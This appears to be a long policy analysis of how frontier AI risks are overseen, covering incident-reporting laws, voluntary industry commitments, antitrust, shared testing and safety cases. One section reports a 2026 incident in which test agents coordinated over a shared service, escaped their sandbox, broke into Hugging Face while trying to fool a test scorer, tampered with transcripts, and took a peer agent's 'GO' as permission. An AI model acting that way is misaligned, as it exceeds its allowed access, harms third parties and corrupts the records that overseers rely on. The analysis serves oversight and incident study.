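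Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had still not given the institute access before release, months after agreeing in principle to government testing. Access improved later. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, and that some had led to fixes. OpenAI also credited CAISI with finding a security flaw in one of its agents, which the company fixed within one business day.

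There is a good case for expert testing even without legal force. Companies can speak candidly to a tester that won't fine them, and engineers usually want to know how someone broke their product. But a flaw that takes a day to fix barely disrupts a developer's plans. A finding that would delay a launch by three weeks would strain its goodwill more, and the institute depends on that goodwill for access. Government testers can also have accidents. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in August happened during the institute's testing.

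### Friday's launch in Brussels, Washington and London

The table shows what each authority could learn and do at the end of 2026, with New York's rules as they will apply from January.

| Authority | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Power over a release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the EU's code of practice | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve it in advance | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
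| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal government | No general deadline | Unclear in law, but effective in June 2026 | None specific to frontier safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | None |

A failed test is not yet an incident, so none of these deadlines would require the company to tell an official about the classifier on Monday. Under the code of practice, a developer normally sends the AI Office its report on a new model by the time the model goes on sale. An EU official might therefore read about the 40 successful attacks on Friday, after customers had started using the model. If an employee used the Commission's whistleblower tool on Tuesday, the official could call the company and warn it of a possible recall.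 The chief executive would have to take this seriously, because hiding the result could bring a separate fine. But the company could respond by delaying the launch only in Europe, which would do little to protect Europeans if someone elsewhere used the model to start an epidemic.

A US federal official could act more quickly. If the government acted as it did in June, the model would already be in its testing program, and a phone call on Wednesday might be enough to stop the launch. But the official would have to know about the failed test, and might not if CAISI's biologists weren't allowed to work on it. And if the company repaired the classifier in three weeks, the official would have no published standard for allowing the launch.

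If the company had supplied the final version of the model, a tester in London could be the first outsider to find the weakness. The tester would send the engineers the attacks that worked, advise them to delay the release, and offer to test the repaired classifier. If the chief executive launched on Friday anyway, the tester could tell British ministers, but they have no power to stop the release either.

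## Joint commitments and industry bodies

Frontier developers could also hold one another to a standard without a law. In the two-developer game, both companies do better if both keep their safeguards than if both cut them, so each has a reason to accept a rule that also binds the other. If every developer released a model only after it passed the same test, none would lose customers to a competitor that skipped it.

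A bargain like this depends on three things:

- a clear promise, so that people can agree on whether a company has kept it;
- a way for the other companies, or someone they trust, to see a breach;
- a cost for breaking the promise that exceeds the gain.

A joint commitment gets harder to keep as more companies join. If each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to keep it, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is 59 percent.

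### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights of unreleased models, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could do.

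In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they drew from the original wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, counting only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

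OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results section. The higher figure can't be right, because if only five companies scored above zero and none exceeded two-thirds, the average can't be more than 21 percent.

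A company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also uninformative, since fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did, because a company got credit even for work it would have done anyway.

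The commitments do badly on all three tests. Some, such as the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", are too vague to judge. The White House created no system for monitoring compliance and set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, it also became unclear to whom the companies still owed their promises. When a reporter asked all 16 whether they would keep them, only a handful clearly said yes, including Inflection AI and Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. IBM criticized mandatory third-party audits in its reply. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, but that doesn't mean they had abandoned their promises, and both scored well on evidence from that year. Still, a company that had quietly stopped keeping its promises would have had little to fear from the new administration.

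### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. The signatories came from several countries and included the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

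That promise is less clear than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. The text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause training in February 2026, so it could argue that it kept its word.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four of the original signatories that had not done so by late 2025: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) had already reported that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they promised. Its standard was strict, since a company that published a framework on time could still fail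 if one element was missing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a lot without developing new practices.

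The study graded documents, not conduct, so a company could score well by writing an excellent framework and then ignoring it. A low score doesn't prove recklessness either, because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. The study's more useful finding is that many companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, which makes it almost impossible to show that they broke a promise. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

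### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade.

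| Company | Overall grade | Preparing for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information raises its overall grade but doesn't improve its plans for extreme risks. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' reports are truthful and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It couldn't grade investment in protecting model weights, for example, because companies rarely publish the details.

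The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and two indicators reflect this. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could run careful tests and still reject such a ban. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and independent experts gave the grades.

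The index is better evidence of how companies' promises are changing. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting alternative in place. The reviewers criticized the retreat, but Anthropic kept its C+ and first place, so the index's grades are at best a mild penalty for breaking a promise.

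### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a permanent industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit that publishes technical reports on topics such as safety frameworks and gives its members a place to share information about risks.

The Forum's six members were the six highest scorers in the White House study, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since Wang and colleagues note that some of the Forum's reports aim to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. But the members are also among the largest developers, and having more staff to write safety documents and more press attention could also explain their scores.

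Results are less favorable on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking of how much companies disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, partly because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies.

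The Forum is most useful when members have little to lose by sharing information, such as a warning about a jailbreak that works on every model. The Forum would find it much harder to tell a member to delay a profitable launch, because its members fund it and can leave.

### The White House Accord

Six companies made the most recent joint promise on September 29, 2026. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted four layers of control:

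- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls as well;
- an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes what they reveal.

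The controls have to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models that break into computer systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, doesn't require anyone to publish their reports, and leaves open what a board committee must do about a serious problem. In the release-day case, a company could set up all four layers, learn from each that the classifier had failed, and still launch without breaking the Accord.

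On December 3, administration officials met the companies to set dates. Some of the promises are firmer than others in Reuters' account. Reuters quotes the words "committed" and "will aim" from the White House's statement, while "agreed" is its own summary.

| Step | Date | Term used for the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | agreed (news agency's word) |
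| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 | agreed (news agency's word) |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "will aim" |

If the news agency's summary is accurate, a company will break a commitment if it has no auditor on January 1, but will only miss a target if its committee first meets in March. The weaker obligation therefore applies to the layer with the best chance of stopping a release. Companies also only have to announce by the end of December how they will introduce the controls, and the controls don't have to be working by then.

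The dates still make the promise clearer than it was in September. Anyone can ask a company on New Year's Day to name its auditor. It will be harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, since six companies had four weeks to hire from a small pool of experts. The published wording also leaves open who sets the "minimum" standard and whether it will be the same for all six companies.

Breaking the promise may have more serious consequences than the Accord's text suggests. The administration kept two models from general release in June without a new law, so a developer has reason to avoid embarrassing the president. But that pressure depends on whether he still cares about the Accord in a year. The Federal Trade Commission could also pursue a company that falsely claimed to have complied, though not one that openly stopped complying.

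### Pausing together

Developers would give up much more by agreeing to slow down than by agreeing to hire auditors. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three set the same condition: well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on identical, verifiable terms. Nobody offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

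In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators on its own, but coordinating on pace requires other developers to take part.

If companies agreed to limit the size of their next training run, each would worry that another was cheating. An evaluator with access to internal systems could check, but it would need to see how each company used its computers, and several current contracts limit evaluators to much narrower questions.

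### Antitrust law

US antitrust law is also an obstacle to joint commitments. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a simple agreement to limit output much like price-fixing. If two developers agreed to delay releasing their models for three weeks, a court could see that as limiting output. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

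Good intentions are a weak defense for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

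This strictness is justified because competitors can also agree to keep safeguards weak. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. An industry body for AI could do similar damage if members were expected not to exceed its "minimum" standard.

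Some joint work on safeguards carries much less legal risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition, so developers can probably exchange information about jailbreaks or design a common test. An agreement not to sell models that fail the test is riskier, but it is easier to defend than one that fixes release dates, because a company whose model passes can launch whenever it likes.

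The government could also give developers some protection from antitrust claims. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge an arrangement, although customers and state governments could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can have officials sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defense against such claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress could write an exemption specifically for AI safety, preferably one that requires officials to attend developers' meetings and doesn't protect agreements to limit safeguards.

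### A shared testing body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an independent body to test frontier models. Such a body could help most by detecting breaches of joint commitments. At present each developer reports results from its own tests, so nobody can tell whether one company's classifier is better than another's. A single tester could attack every model with the same methods and effort.

Sending models to the tester could also reduce the antitrust problem, because developers wouldn't have to tell one another what they were building or when they planned to sell it.

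But a testing body has no effect on a company that can ignore its results. Developers would have to agree beforehand not to release a model that failed, or a legislature would have to forbid its release. If developers also funded the body, it would have the same conflict of interest as auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, although a single developer would find it harder to switch to another tester. A compulsory levy and a board without an industry majority would reduce this conflict.

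US brokerage firms work under an arrangement like this. The law requires most of them to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by their fees. It writes rules, inspects members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A firm can't avoid strict inspections by resigning, because it generally needs membership to deal with the public.

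### How nuclear operators made ratings matter

The US nuclear industry is the most encouraging example of competitors, or at least peers, policing one another. Companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and rates the plant on a scale from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, which encourages staff to be frank, but the ratings affect companies in several ways:

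- Chief executives learn how their plants rank in front of their peers, so the head of a badly run plant can't easily hide it from people whose respect matters.
- The industry's own mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down if the industry fails to correct a serious problem.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered, because INPO's peer pressure worked much better after the regulator closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but its owner did too little in response. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism of senior management to the company's directors, and the two top executives soon left.

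Safety improved markedly after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to roughly one a year in the 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules in the same period. Both INPO and the Commission have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

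AI developers would find it harder to cooperate as nuclear operators did. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a company could teach a neighbor to run a plant better without losing customers. Operators could also usually recover the cost of improvements through electricity rates. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an embarrassing failure at one may help the other. No insurer is ready to adjust premiums to the safety of a frontier model, and no US regulator has clear authority to keep a model off the market.

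Developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since one catastrophe could lead governments to restrict all of them. They could start with confidential inspections by a joint team, with the results read out to all the chief executives and board committee chairs. This would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to publish a security weakness. But Peach Bottom suggests that a company under commercial pressure might ignore the embarrassment until someone could stop it from selling its product.

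### A call to the rival before Friday

In the release-day case, the company signed the Seoul commitments, and by its own framework the model is too dangerous to release, so its promise not to release it is unusually clear. But only about 30 people know about the failed test, and the signatories have no agreed way to punish the company if it launches on Friday.

The chief executive might want to call the rival and suggest that both wait three weeks. The company's lawyers would almost certainly object, because two competitors would be agreeing on when to sell their products. The company could lawfully delay on its own and publicly explain why. It could also use the Frontier Model Forum to warn the rival about the weakness that most of the 40 successful attacks relied on. The rival's classifier may have the same flaw, and its engineers would have until the following Monday to check, but the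 rival would still decide for itself whether to delay.

Suppose instead that both companies had agreed a year earlier, with the government's approval, not to release any model that fails a shared test. An independent tester would find four times the permitted number of successful attacks and tell both the company and an official who could enforce the agreement. The launch would stop, and the chief executive wouldn't have to wonder whether the rival was skimping on safeguards, because the rival's model would face the same test.

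The company could still fall 18 days behind if the rival passed, because a joint standard protects a developer only from losing to competitors with worse safeguards. This risk would give the company a commercial reason to start work on its next classifier earlier.

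## One incident traced through every holder

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff, directors, outside investigators and government officials all became involved at some point, but nobody stopped the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Greenblatt and his co-authors at METR estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, and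 about 700 joined the attack.

They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### From the first warning to the public reports

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

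| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages on the shared service and used it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym | The on-call staff, who advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 to 7 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and let testing resume | The leaders of the response, who did not grasp what the messages meant |
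| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | The public |

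OpenAI's staff were the first to notice the agents misbehaving, about six weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself before OpenAI did, and ended it six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

### What OpenAI's staff and directors knew

The on-call staff had an understandable reason to let the test continue on June 27. An alert about hacking is less surprising during a hacking test, and the activity they were investigating was inside OpenAI's research systems. They had no obvious reason to think another company was in danger.

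OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on July 7 is harder to defend. Responders had just found that agents had administrator-level control of a service meant to give them limited access to software. The responders closed the route they had found, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after opening a security incident. The agents found another way onto the internet within about a day.

People at the company already had the information that might have changed this decision. The team in May had seen an agent use the messages and reach the internet without permission. The on-call staff in June had recognized that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The company accepts that it should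 have responded sooner to some early signals.

Executives may also have had a more general warning, if the two employees who reportedly complained about weak monitoring described events correctly. OpenAI had systems for reading models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee do not appear in OpenAI's timeline before the intrusion. The group mostly reviews safeguards for releases, and this research model was not intended for release. The committee could have demanded an explanation if someone had told it about the June alert, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the committee later oversaw the company's review, in which external advisers took part.

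### What outsiders could do

Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access but had no control over the tests they came from. Other companies' safeguards also hindered its investigation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack because their filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying malicious code from someone writing it. Hugging Face instead examined more than 17,000 recorded events with an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers.

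METR and Redwood Research had no role until the end of July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigations of such incidents to cover root causes, including which training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The agreement with OpenAI was narrower, covering seven questions about the models and their behavior between June 26 and July 13 and excluding how the behavior arose in training. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the missed warning in May, and none of the seven questions covered why staff had let the tests continue in June and July.

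The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

California's law on licensed verifiers, Illinois's yearly audits and the European Commission's enforcement powers were all still to come. OpenAI's report mentions no insurer.

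California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. LawAI thinks it is far from clear whether state reporting laws applied. If they don't cover an attack by 700 agents on another company, officials have little chance to act on earlier, less obvious warning signs.

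Criminal law may not fit much better. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI with computer crime, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released onto the internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't meant to damage them. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have a harder case.

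Industry bodies could have spread a warning in June, but only if OpenAI had understood what it was seeing. In September, three state lawmakers asked the leading developers to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The White House Accord came later that month.

### Telling those affected, and paying for the damage

OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, the day it found evidence that its agents might be responsible and nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Nearly all of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing, so a law requiring notice within, say, 72 hours of discovery would not have made the notice come sooner.

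An earlier warning might have helped more. On May 26, agents in a separate research project had used leaked passwords belonging to Hugging Face users and set up a small program on its site. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July attack, and its report doesn't include the date when anyone at the company first noticed the activity. But the July agents also started with leaked user credentials. If OpenAI had spotted the May activity and reported it, Hugging Face might have searched for other exposed credentials and cancelled them.

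Some of the others affected waited longer for a public account. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not given details about four other services its agents had hacked. The August report describes in detail how the agents used one platform but calls it only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of harm there beyond one user's account, so the platform may have had good reason to want privacy. But because it is unnamed, its other customers have to rely on that finding without knowing that it concerns them.

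Hugging Face did much of the cleanup. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists, with its staff working around the clock. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. TechSpot describes these requests as an alternative to legal action. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either by late July, eWeek reports.

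OpenAI also paid for its own investigation and lost time when it paused training. But it had chosen to run the tests, while Hugging Face had no say in the risk.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. Nearly everyone connected with the Hugging Face incident could point to someone else:

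- The team that saw the messages in May could say that responding to security incidents was another group's job.
- The on-call staff could say that they had only given advice about one test.
- The leaders in July could say that nobody had explained the messages to them.
- Executives and directors could say that the alerts had never reached them.
- OpenAI could point to unknown flaws in the shared service, which another company had developed, and to Hugging Face's own vulnerabilities.

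It could also blame the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Most of these excuses are partly true, but they don't count equally. Outsiders supplied some of the weaknesses, while OpenAI decided to run persistent hacking agents with reduced safeguards and to restart them after they had taken over part of its systems. So it is reasonable to hold the company responsible for the damage without first working out which employee made the worst mistake.

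That settles who should pay, but not what the next on-call engineer should do. Thompson rejected blaming either whoever was at the top or the organization as a whole, because each approach can excuse individuals who could have acted differently. A company can make individual responsibility clearer beforehand by naming one person who must decide whether a test stops, and a deputy for weekends. OpenAI says it is now specifying which teams must respond to such incidents, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

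Responsibility also became unclear among the agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face would be unauthorized, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the second had no authority to give it.

### Four checks with one blind spot

Several overseers can still be better than one, because each may catch what the others miss. The benefit is smaller when they miss the same things.

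Suppose a safety team, a board committee, an outside evaluator and a regulator each miss 20 percent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 600.

Now suppose all four rely on the same company records, and 10 percent of faults leave no trace in them. All four will miss those faults, so the combined miss rate is at least 10 percent, more than 60 times higher than if they missed faults independently. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fifth overseer who reads the same records can't bring the rate below 10 percent. But if one of the four uses a separate source of information and still misses 20 percent of faults, the rate drops to about 2 percent.

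Each sandbox was supposed to isolate one agent, but they all depended on the same software service, so one flaw in that service could defeat the separation between them. OpenAI concludes that companies need several security controls that work independently of one another.

The same principle applies to a developer's overseers. OpenAI's managers, its board committee and the METR and Redwood investigators all depended mainly on records that OpenAI had kept and collected. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

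They tested how complete the new set was by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a sensible check for accidental gaps, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't fully rule out something missing from both.

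The agents had also tampered with some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but a reader can't tell from the published versions. The tampering the investigators found was small and easy to spot, and they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler cases.

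The investigators analyzed the transcripts with the help of AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Another developer's model would have been a more independent check, but OpenAI would have had to give up control of its confidential transcripts or run a rival's model on its own machines.

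Only Hugging Face had its own evidence. It had recorded the attack on its systems, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's software service. When the companies compared their findings on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. This independent information let them confirm the connection within a day. Regulators could get some of the same benefit by collecting reports from victims, cloud providers and software suppliers as well as from developers.

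### Who has to prove what

On June 27, testing continued because the people raising the alarm had to show that the test was dangerous enough to stop, and nobody had.

OpenAI has since reversed this for its most serious alerts. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The activity behind the June alert was real, so the new rule would probably have stopped the test if the company had classed the alert as serious.

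The new rule will stop some harmless tests, but it can still be worthwhile. If a pause costs $1 million and a missed attack costs $100 million, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 percent. A responder who waits until an attack seems more likely than not will wait far too long.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain requires one for offshore oil and gas platforms, under rules it introduced after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to show how it controls the risk of a major accident, and the regulator has to accept the case before the platform can operate.

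A safety case for the tests that OpenAI restarted on July 7 might have claimed that agents couldn't reach the internet, that they couldn't communicate with one another, and that staff would notice and stop them if they did either. OpenAI had poor evidence for all three claims. Agents had just found a way around its controls, it had not tested thoroughly for other routes, and its staff had already seen the behavior without stopping it. Anyone required to write the safety case would have needed to ask the earlier teams what they had seen.

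A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. The independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly. A developer that has already booked the computers for its next training run will be under similar pressure to write a safety case that supports going ahead.

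Critics of safety cases can fairly object that nobody can prove a new model harmless, so a strict enough standard would end frontier training. The standard therefore has to be an acceptable level of risk, which somebody must set. If the developer sets that level, writes the safety case and judges it, the burden of proof has hardly shifted. It shifts only if someone who isn't responsible for the launch or the training schedule can inspect the raw evidence, seek evidence elsewhere and refuse permission.

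In the release-day case, this would require the chief executive to show by Friday that the model was safe enough to release, even though the classifier let through four times the permitted number of attacks. The safety lead wouldn't have to prove that the 40 successful attacks could lead to a real weapon. If the evidence was still unclear on Friday morning, the company would delay the release.
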